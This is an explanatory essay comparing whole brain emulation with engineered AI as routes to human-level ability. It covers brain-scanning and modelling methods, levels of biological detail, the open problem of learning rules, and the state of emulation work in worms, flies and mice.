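# Whole brain emulation and task-specific AI: which comes first, and what each means for safety

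## The two routes and what is being compared

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave much as the original brain would have. Nobody has yet done this for a human. Emulation is one of two broad routes to a machine with human-level ability. The other is to write or train software to do things well without copying anyone's brain, which is how engineers made chess programs, speech recognisers and chatbots. AI safety researchers have been comparing the two routes for more than a decade. Emulation is attractive partly because a copied person might keep their conscience.

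### How to copy a brain

Neurons are the cells that do most of a brain's signalling. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and, if they add up to enough, fires a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a thin fibre. When the pulse reaches a synapse, the junction between the fibre and another neuron, it usually releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. Even one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

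Their survey divides the work of emulation into three steps. In the first, researchers record neurons in a living animal, using fine electrodes or microscopes that detect fluorescent molecules signalling each cell's activity. In some experiments they also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond. In the second step, which destroys the brain, technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image the slices under an electron microscope. AI software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In the third step, modellers write equations for the neurons and synapses, connect them according to the connectome, and tune the unknown numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings. They can test the model against recordings they didn't use for tuning, or give it a simulated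 body and see whether it moves like the animal.

Researchers record living brains because a map of every connection can show that one neuron touches another without showing how the second will respond. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the Oxford technical report that founded the field in its modern form, listed the main capabilities as scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model, with no separate step for recording a living brain. Recording is now its own step because, as Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet reliably work out what a circuit does from its structure alone. They also define a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons.

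### Emulation and simulation

Both documents use "simulation" to mean something that matches a system's outputs. An emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Plenty of software imitates people without reproducing those causes.

Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that changes with inputs I according to a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that only simulates the system can therefore match its outputs through a well-chosen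 G, even though its state changes by a different rule.

No model of a brain could reproduce exactly what the original does, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Under this standard, the model must do something the original might well have done, even if the original did something else.

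Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and may be very convincing on subjects the diary covers. If it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have written the same pages.

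The example makes emulation look slightly better than it is. People also fabricate childhood memories, and a faithful emulation would do so wherever its original did. But it would make the same errors as the original, from the same causes, and this is the property that matters for predicting how a copy will act in an untested situation. An emulation can still be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be measured against the living brain.

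Some writers drop the causal requirement. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an emulation as any program that truly behaves as a human does, even over long periods. A good enough imitation would meet that definition, but there would be less reason to expect it to keep behaving like a human in new conditions.

### The ladder of success

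Success in emulation comes by degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the degrees as a ladder.

| Rung | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects in a brain at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined, so that each object has an entry |
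| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic brain activity, such as a waking state or deep sleep |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, passing for the original among people who know them |
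| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the same person, or a true continuation of that person |

The two authors acknowledge that the bottom rungs are not emulations, and they set aside all of rung 6 because they consider it too poorly understood to work with.

Different arguments about emulation depend on different rungs. A claim that emulation has reached human-level ability requires rung 4. Rung 3 is not enough, because a frozen emulation, meaning a brain model whose synapses never change, might show normal waking activity and still be unable to learn, and rung 4 requires learning. The argument that an emulation would be safe because it copies somebody trustworthy requires rung 5, since a species-generic model could have anyone's character. Rung 6a concerns whether emulations could do useful work at an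 acceptable price. Brain research can begin to affect the rest of AI at the lowest rung, with a parts list or a scan. The effect can also come from a partial brain emulation, a working model of some part of a brain, which the ladder leaves out. Rungs 6b and 6c would matter a great deal to anyone thinking of having themselves copied, but they matter much less for predicting what the copy would do.

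### Kinds of AI

De novo AI is the general name for the second route, and it covers any AI that people engineer or train rather than copy from a brain. It includes artificial neural networks, the technology behind nearly all of today's leading systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these networks as layers of connected units "loosely inspired" by biological neurons, but they are still de novo AI because the strength of each connection is not copied from a brain. Training sets it by adjusting the connection when the network makes mistakes. The diary model is also de novo AI, even though one person wrote everything in the diary.

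Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain without copying any particular brain. Strictly speaking, it is also de novo AI, but Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, treats it as a separate route because its builders, unlike other AI developers, would need to understand how the brain works. A simulated human brain that isn't modeled on any particular person's is harder to classify, and Eth places it somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. One problem with such a brain is that there is no original to check it against. This problem has a precedent in the first connectome of the worm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, which was a composite of more than one animal.

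Task-specific AI does one task or a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model trained on enormous quantities of text, handles many kinds of task. A language model that a company has tuned for one job, such as answering questions about insurance claims, falls between the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, counts such a model as general-purpose. European regulators lean the same way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Treating the tuned model as general-purpose also seems right for questions of safety, because it may keep many abilities that its narrow job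 doesn't need.

The Commission's rule of thumb counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count even if it passes the threshold, as the law firm Freshfields points out. In other cases, the line between general-purpose and narrow AI looks more like convention. The 2026 safety report counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to related tasks such as finding where small molecules bind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow, although they have to perceive, predict and steer.

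Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Definitions differ in which humans they use as the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and ranking it against a sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tests measure what a system can do regardless of how it does it, so an emulation and a language model could take the same ones.

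The current hard case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. Burnell and colleagues had already warned that a model's measured intelligence depends on the equipment around it.

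An emulated person would be hard to classify for a different reason. No single human matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and an emulated surgeon would know no more contract law than the surgeon did. Eth simply counts emulation as a form of AGI, but strictly it would take many copies, trained in different professions, to meet the definition.

### Why the comparison has shifted

The older literature compared emulation simply with "AI". Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation had a well-defined goal, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success. Similarly, *Intelligence explosion analysis draft 2 snippet 1*, a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, said that emulation might be largely an engineering problem, and so more predictable than other kinds of AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint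 work with Carl Shulman, asked whether people could make emulation come first as a strategy for safety. This literature hardly considered task-specific AI as a competitor to emulation. Programs that did one thing well were useful, but it was far from clear that they would lead to general AI.

Task-specific AI has led to more general systems. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, brought large gains in translation and in image and speech recognition, and the 2026 safety report traces the most advanced general-purpose models back to that work. Language models developed broad abilities even though their training starts with a single task, predicting the next word of a text. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist Musser reports an explanation, possibly incomplete, from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google: predicting words well takes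 grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters this task becomes able to do many others.

Comparing emulation with task-specific AI therefore now means making two comparisons. One is between emulation and general-purpose models, the descendants of task-specific research, as routes to human-level ability. The other is between emulation and AI that developers deliberately keep to particular tasks, as ways of staying safe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists emulation as a path to AGI independent of progress in machine learning, with its own bottlenecks and milestones that are easier to measure. This overstates its independence, since AI software already traces the neurons.

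### Three separate questions

The two routes can be compared on which arrives first and on which is safer once a system exists. Emulation counts as having arrived at rung 4, and task-specific AI counts as having arrived at AGI. A person can consistently hold that emulation would be safer but will come too late to matter. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, treats timing and safety separately. It argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work, and that the case for their safety is weak anyway.

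A third question is whether research on one route affects the other, and the answer could undermine a plan based on the first two. The essay against emulation research argues that work toward a whole brain emulation will inevitably produce partial ones first, and that AI developers could use those to build more dangerous systems. Eth similarly worries that pursuing emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. If either is right, someone convinced that emulation would be safer once achieved could still have good reason not to fund research toward it.

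## Copying a brain by understanding only its parts

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that emulation could let people build a mind without knowing how minds work. They said researchers would need a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a brain, along with the local update rules that determine how each part changes from one moment to the next.

The hypothesis depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Component-level understanding means knowing how the brain's parts behave and interact, such as which neurons in a patch of cortex connect and how they respond to signals. Functional understanding means knowing why the patch is arranged that way and how its activity produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that the two are logically separate, so scientists could in principle know everything about the parts and still have no idea how they produce intelligence.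 Suppose, as they do, that neurons firing in rhythm help the brain bind separate features into one concept. If the rhythm comes from the properties of the neurons and their connections, an accurate model of them will also produce the rhythm, even if its builders have never thought about binding.

In the notation introduced earlier, f was the rule that takes a whole brain from one state to the next. Nobody would ever have to write f down. Modellers would write a small rule for each kind of part:

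x_i(t+1) = f_k(x_i(t), s_i(t))

Here x_i is the state of part i, k is its kind, and s_i is the set of signals it receives from the parts that connect to it. The database lists every part's kind, starting state and connections, and the computer applies the rules repeatedly.

Large language models suggest that it is possible to know a system's parts in detail without understanding how they produce intelligence. Developers know the strength of every connection in these models and can record the activity of every unit. As a commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* pointed out, this hasn't brought anyone much closer to a theory of intelligence. Language models also make emulation look less special than it did in 2008, because training is another way to get abilities that nobody can fully explain.

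### The six premises

That scientists could know the parts without understanding the whole doesn't mean that knowing the parts would be enough to build a working copy. Sandberg and Bostrom list what else would have to be true:

1. Computability: a computer can calculate whatever the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour.
2. Total understanding isn't required: knowledge of the parts and their interactions is enough. They call this "non-organicism".
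3. Scale separation: at some level between the atom and the whole brain, a model can ignore everything finer and still behave correctly.
4. Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
5. Simulation tractability: a computer that people could actually build can run the model.
6. Brain-centredness: the model must include the brain and some parts of the body, but not the entire body.

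Most of the many philosophical objections to computability are weak. A digital computer can represent an analog signal in steps as fine as needed, which answers the objection that brains are analog and computers are digital. A signal stored in M bits has a signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 log₁₀(2^M) decibels, or 6 decibels per bit, and this ratio only has to exceed that of the brain's own signals. Electrical recordings from brain tissue commonly show fluctuations of a few millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio that eight or so bits would roughly match. Some brain models already use eight bits or fewer, according to *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025).

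Another objection is that thought depends on quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that quantum states in neurons break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds at most, about ten orders of magnitude too fast to affect ordinary neural activity. They consider it very unlikely that an emulation would need quantum computing. If they are wrong, the prospects for emulation would be much worse, because none of the scanning methods they considered could capture the necessary information.

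Brain-centredness also looks fairly safe, though an emulation would need to include more than the brain. The spinal cord does some learning, so an emulation with a generic cord might need months of subjective time to learn to use it, and its simulated body would be essentially paralysed until then. But the human cord has only about 13.5 million neurons, so scanning and modelling it along with the brain would require almost no extra resources. The body also supplies the brain with nutrients and hormones. A model of this would have to cover perhaps 2,500 compounds, most of whose concentrations change no faster than about once a second.

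A scan of dead tissue records the brain's structure but loses what the neurons were doing. However, people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, and they were still themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom infer from this that an emulation would probably lose its memory of the period just before the scan and little else.

### Scale separation

Scale separation is a harder premise to be confident about. A system has it when events at very different scales of size, time or energy hardly affect one another, so a model of the large scale can leave out the small one. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which enormous numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. Physicists can accurately model how the laser's patterns of light grow and decay without following any of the atoms. Computers have scale separation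 too, so software that imitates an old games console can track the console's ones and zeros and ignore the electric currents that carried them. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep affecting large ones, so a model has to include all of the small-scale flow to predict the large-scale flow.

It's possible to put the condition more exactly. Let x be the complete state of a brain, down to its molecules, and let c(x) be a coarser description that keeps only some of the facts, such as voltages and synaptic strengths. The brain has scale separation at the coarser level if there is a rule F such that

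c(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, c(x))

with an error smaller than the brain's own noise. In words, someone who knows only the coarse state now, and the inputs I, can work out the coarse state a moment later.

If the condition fails, two brains could have the same coarse state and receive the same inputs, yet behave differently because of molecular differences that the description left out. No choice of F could fix this, because F would start from the same information in both cases. A model at that level might still behave in interesting ways, but it would only be a simulation, because it would be missing some of the causes of what the brain does next. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation is infeasible if no suitable level exists. Modellers could always try a finer level, and Sandberg and Bostrom think separation at the scale of atoms is likely, but modelling every atom in a brain would need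 an enormous amount of computing power.

Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses. This is a reason to doubt that a brain model could use clusters of neurons as its smallest parts. It is much weaker evidence that the model must simulate the chemistry inside each neuron, which might still reduce to a few numbers per synapse.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected modellers to find out which biological details matter by emulating small pieces of nervous system at several levels of detail and seeing which ones worked. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe that question as central and unresolved. Their candidates include glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the drift of signalling molecules through tissue. They want researchers to answer the question first in worms,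 fish and flies, where they can collect nearly all the data and then test which of it a model can leave out.

### Eleven levels of detail

John Fiala introduced a scheme for classifying brain models at the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it. The scheme divides the possible models into eleven levels. From level 4 onwards, each level mostly keeps the detail of the previous one and adds finer detail.

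| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information and how the brain processes it, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, linked by a wiring plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population model | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing states of synapses |
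| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across each neuron's membrane |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The positions of individual molecules |
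| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Levels further down the table require less understanding and more computing power. At level 10 the rules are mostly basic mechanics, which physicists know well, but the model has to follow every molecule. At level 5 the modeller needs to understand the complicated biophysics of membranes. At level 1 there is little to compute, but the modeller must know what each region of the brain is for, which is the functional understanding that emulation was supposed to avoid. The data also change, from vast quantities of simple facts at the bottom of the table to fewer but very complex facts at the top.

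So a project could avoid needing nearly all understanding of the brain only by emulating it at a level of detail that would be too expensive to run. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes a more general objection. It grants that a "copy only" project, using a hypothetical scanner that located every atom, would be logically coherent. But it argues that people who say emulation is easier than it looks usually propose shortcuts that require some knowledge of how the brain works.

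A commenter on the essay goes further and calls emulation without understanding totally impractical. The commenter says that even the fastest modern computer can't run *Pong*, a video game from 1972, in real time if it has to simulate the individual transistors in a chip, and concludes that what matters is understanding the logic of the algorithm. This seems too strong. Knowing that transistors act as switches is component-level understanding, and it would let a modeller replace their physics with ones and zeros, using far less computation, without knowing what game the chip runs. The example does show that a complete physical description of a part isn't enough to build a model that is practical to run. Somebody also has to discover which of the part's properties matter to the rest of the machine.

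Most people at the workshop thought that emulating a brain would require a model at level 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about higher-level, less detailed models, and two thought that early emulations might have to include some elements from levels 8 and 9, even if later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture the full contribution of ion channels and chemical signals inside the cell. The consensus corresponded to scanning at a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. It came from an informal poll at a small meeting (Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name), and nobody had an emulation to test it against. Sandberg and Bostrom used it as a guess to plan around, which is reasonable.

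In a 2025 paper, Linssen and Koene, who was one of the thirteen, argue that a physical system has no single correct level of description. Detailed models of neurons divide each cell into up to thousands of compartments, and modellers can usually merge many of these without changing the cell's responses much. The error grows gradually as they merge more, and there is no established rule for when to stop. If the rest of the brain is like this, there may be no sharp cut-off to find, and greater accuracy would just require more detail. That makes emulation more forgiving in one way, since a slightly wrong level gives a slightly wrong model, but Linssen and Koene warn that errors too small to notice individually could interact and add up. They would choose the level by testing the finished emulation on a wide range of skills and comparing its performance with the original person's.

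### Fast signalling

Whether scientists can model the parts well enough depends on the timescale. Over milliseconds to seconds, the task is to predict when a neuron will fire. The simplest useful rule for this, known as integrate-and-fire, treats the neuron as a leaky container of charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·J

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, V₀ its resting value, J the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance, and τ a constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets the voltage. The more realistic Hodgkin–Huxley models also track ion channels as they open and close. Synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with repeated use, which modellers can capture with one to three extra variables per synapse.

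*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes this part of the problem as probably tractable, because experimenters have been validating the equations for decades. The memo's main open question is whether a neuron can be modelled as a single point or needs several compartments, which would take about a hundred times as much computing. It also argues that fast signalling is robust, since people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. This evidence is only indirect, because an injury leaves the remaining neurons working normally, while a bad model could make every neuron slightly wrong at once.

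Researchers who know the form of an equation must also find the numbers to put into it for a particular cell. *Straightforward Steps to Marginally Improve Odds of Whole Brain Emulation*, a post by someone with experience in electrophysiology, counted only 107 cells in the Allen Institute's brain atlas with a full model tuned to reproduce the cell's measured electrical behaviour. As Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge, recordings of a brain's normal activity often fit many different sets of numbers equally well. To narrow them down, experimenters have to interfere with chosen neurons and see what changes, which they can't do throughout a human brain.

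The alternative is to infer the numbers from a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Holler and colleagues (2021), who measured synapses electrically in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. If researchers could find and check more relationships like this in small animals, modellers could apply them to larger brains. According to the essay against emulation research, however, synaptic strength is just one electrical property, and a working model needs much more. Electron microscopes also show very little about which molecules a synapse contains, and those molecules affect how it works. For fast signalling, then, the claim about parts has reasonable support, because scientists know what kind of rule they need and have at least one example of inferring a number for it from a scan.

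### The rules for learning

Learning is much less well understood. Lasting changes in the strength of a synapse take minutes to hours. Synapses grow and disappear over hours to weeks, and the branches of neurons can change shape over months. These slower changes depend on long chains of chemical reactions, genes switching on and off, and the production of new proteins. Modellers have equations for how synapses change, and these fit the results of stimulating a synapse in particular ways in the laboratory. According to the 2026 memo, nobody knows whether they also hold for the natural activity of a living brain. The equations leave out sleep, stress, hormones, drugs and genetic differences, all of which affect long-term memory.

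Linssen and Koene give an example of how the relevant detail might extend down to molecules. A common variant of the COMT gene, which codes for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, is associated with better working memory. Hundreds of other places in the genome are very weakly associated with intelligence test scores. These associations suggest that modellers can't ignore molecular differences altogether. They don't show which level of detail an emulation must model, since a gene might act through some simple quantity such as the amount of dopamine available.

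The main obstacle is measurement. To learn the rule by which a synapse changes, you would want to examine it closely, let the animal live for a few hours and then examine it again. Electron microscopy destroys the tissue, so each synapse can be imaged only once. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses, is destructive too. Imaging a second animal doesn't solve the problem, because there is no reason to expect it to have a matching synapse that started in the same state. The best microscopes for living brains can image the same spot repeatedly, but only to a depth of about a millimetre and without the finest detail. Researchers can also measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but conditions there differ from those in a brain.

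The memo argues that modellers need a large set of examples in which a neuron of a known type, in a known state, receives known inputs and ends up in a new state after a known time. It considers three ways to get them.

One approach is to work backwards from coarse measurements of whole brains. The memo expresses strong scepticism about this because the measurements average over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules for synapses could produce the same average.

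Another approach is to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and measure their molecular state. Each measurement captures one end point and might cost $30 to $100 at scale. A million measurements would therefore cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. The neurons also take one to three months to mature before an experiment can start.

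The last approach is to simulate a small piece of a synapse molecule by molecule and derive the rule from what happens. Because a simulation isn't destructive, it gives the whole history of a change as well as its end point. But simulating ten seconds of one signalling process in one of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit took about 2,400 hours of processor time. The memo estimates that this approach would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as growing neurons. These are rough figures from appendices that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote.

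Molecular simulation would be a compromise, because modellers would simulate only a speck of tissue at level 10 to find a rule that a whole-brain model could use at level 5 or 6. This would also test scale separation directly, because if no simple rule summarised the molecular results, modellers would know they had to work at a finer level.

The memo does offer one encouraging argument. People probably differ mostly in their wiring, not their update rules, so researchers might have to work out the rules only once and could then reuse them, perhaps with adjustments for each person's genes. If so, the distinction between database and rules would be useful in practice, because the database would describe an individual and the rules would describe people in general. Errors in the rules could still change the personality of everyone copied with them.

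### Why a frozen emulation falls short

Little is known about the learning rules, and according to the memo, most demonstrations so far and most estimates of what an emulation would require leave them out. Some of the models let synapses strengthen or weaken for a few seconds, but they include no lasting change. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that their survey offers only a glimpse of how brains change with experience.

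A frozen emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Some of what people hold in mind from moment to moment may consist of ongoing brain activity, which fast signalling could sustain without any change in the synapses, so the emulation might follow a sentence to its end. But it could not remember the conversation afterwards, learn a colleague's name or get better at a job. A more pessimistic view, from the essay against emulation research, is that such a model might be accurate for 30 seconds but not for ten minutes, and that it couldn't really think, because thinking involves forming new concepts. Nobody has run the experiment, so the limit is a guess, but almost anything people would want an emulated person to do takes longer than ten minutes.

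Machine learning could also fill the gap, by training the missing rules until the whole model performs well. The resulting model may be able to learn, but if training rewards only performance, there is no particular reason for the new rules to match the brain's. That part of the model would be a simulation, and according to the essay, the model would probably drift away from the original person as it learned.

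### How much functional understanding is still necessary

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation would require some functional understanding of the brain. Researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and some knowledge of high-level brain activity to check whether a model is working. They expected a successful project to give researchers a broad knowledge of low-level processes but leave them far from fully understanding the mind.

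Researchers can check a model without a theory of the behavior it reproduces. For example, they can compare a model's sleep with a mouse's, spike for spike, without knowing why mice sleep. They still have to decide how close the match must be, and there is no scientific consensus on that, according to Brown, one of the people MIT's McGovern Institute consulted about emulation.

Choosing the data is more demanding. Suppose a team wants to know whether it can ignore glia. In a worm or a fish, it could build the model without them and check whether the predictions get worse, which takes time but doesn't require a theory. This method mostly fails for a human brain because researchers can't record enough individual neurons to compare with the model, a limit Zanichelli and colleagues expect to persist for the foreseeable future. The team would then have to assume that what holds for fish holds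 for people, or understand glia well enough to explain why they don't matter. The scan destroys the brain, so a team that guessed wrong couldn't collect the missing data afterward.

### One good neuron or many kinds

One proposal for making whole brain emulation easier is to model a single neuron extremely well and copy the model across the brain. The same might work for a minicolumn, a small cluster of neurons that recurs throughout the cortex. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* rejects this shortcut because, although some parts of the brain are fairly uniform, others vary a great deal, and some kinds of neuron are rare or hard to get at. A model that worked for the common, accessible neurons could be wrong about the rest.

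Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* discusses a very simple model in which a neuron adds up weighted inputs from its neighbours. The model approximates many neurons well but fails badly for some. The gene family that includes the voltage-sensitive ion channels has at least 143 members, and their products combine and change in ways that could multiply the variety of channels by ten or more. Sandberg and Bostrom note that neurons may vary less in behaviour than in their channels, because different mixtures of channels can produce similar electrical responses. But researchers would still have to establish which neurons share a rule before copying it from one to another.

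Defenders of emulation can reply that a brain is an information-processing system that happens to be made of cells. Many of the things cells do to stay alive have nothing to do with thinking, so a model could leave out much of their molecular detail and keep the structures that carry information. The essay concedes that this reply has some force, and that emulation must be easier than simulating every protein and fat molecule. But it raises the question of how the modeller will account for changes in the shape of a neuron's membrane, or for genes whose activity over hours changes how the neuron responds within milliseconds.

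The gene example is a smaller problem than it sounds, because a model can treat the state of a gene as a slowly changing number that the fast equations take as an input. But nobody knows the rule for how that number changes. If the rule depends on a few chemical concentrations, experiments in a dish might find it, and the workshop's guess of levels 4 to 6 could be about right. If it depends on how particular proteins have joined together and where they are, modellers would need levels 8 and 9 at some 170 trillion synapses. Expansion microscopy, the best current method for seeing molecules in tissue at that scale, can label about twenty kinds of molecule.

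## How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 300 neurons. Schons argues in *Building Brains on a Computer* that an emulation would need at least a wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells and chemical modulators, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. A survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, led by Schons, scored published brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all ten.

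Some brain models take their wiring from a scanned brain and let activity spread through it, as an emulation would. In others, a modeller or a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the output looks right, which makes them simulations, however much biology they contain. Many models do some of both, so it's important to check which part of a model produces its results.

The table covers the five species in the survey. Most of the figures date from September 2025.

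| Species and neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | Leading model | Emulation or simulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten animals | About half | 136 detailed neurons in a simulated body | Simulation with realistic parts |
| Larval zebrafish, about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000, once a second | Separate models of single circuits | Mostly simulation |
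| Fruit fly, about 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain and nerve cord | Top third of the brain, cell by cell | Nearly the whole brain, with simple neurons | Partial emulation |
| Mouse, about 70 million | 1 mm³, or 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, twice a second | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex | Partial emulation at best |
| Human, 86 billion | 1 mm³, about a millionth of the brain | Tiny patches, in patients | 86 billion simple neurons with estimated wiring | Simulation |

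### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. They spent much of that time tracing neurons in coloured pen on printed electron micrographs. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells.

The most advanced model of the worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, and models 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, then based each of the others on whichever of the five it most resembled in function. They optimised the synapses until the correlations between neurons matched those in recordings of live worms, with a mean squared error of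 0.076. The network drives a soft simulated body with 96 muscles, and sensory signals from the body feed back into the network. The simulated worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag.

Removing BAAIWorm's synapses and gap junctions, or its neurons' branches, disrupted the network's activity and made the simulated worm worse at moving forward. This shows that the crawling depends on the network, but it is weak evidence that the network works like a real worm's, because almost any network tuned as a whole would perform worse with parts removed. The strengths of BAAIWorm's synapses come from fitting, and more than half of the neurons are missing, so it is closer to a simulation than its detail suggests.

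Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks, without building in biological detail, on recordings from 284 worms to predict the neurons' future activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. If errors keep shrinking at the same rate as data is added, extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm still has no faithful emulation, even though it has so few neurons and its connectome was mapped 40 years ago. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The connectome leaves out too much of what an emulation needs. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where the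 wiring suggested they would.

One reason is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells that have no synapse with the releasing neuron. The worm has more than 300 of them, and researchers have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model of the worm includes them.

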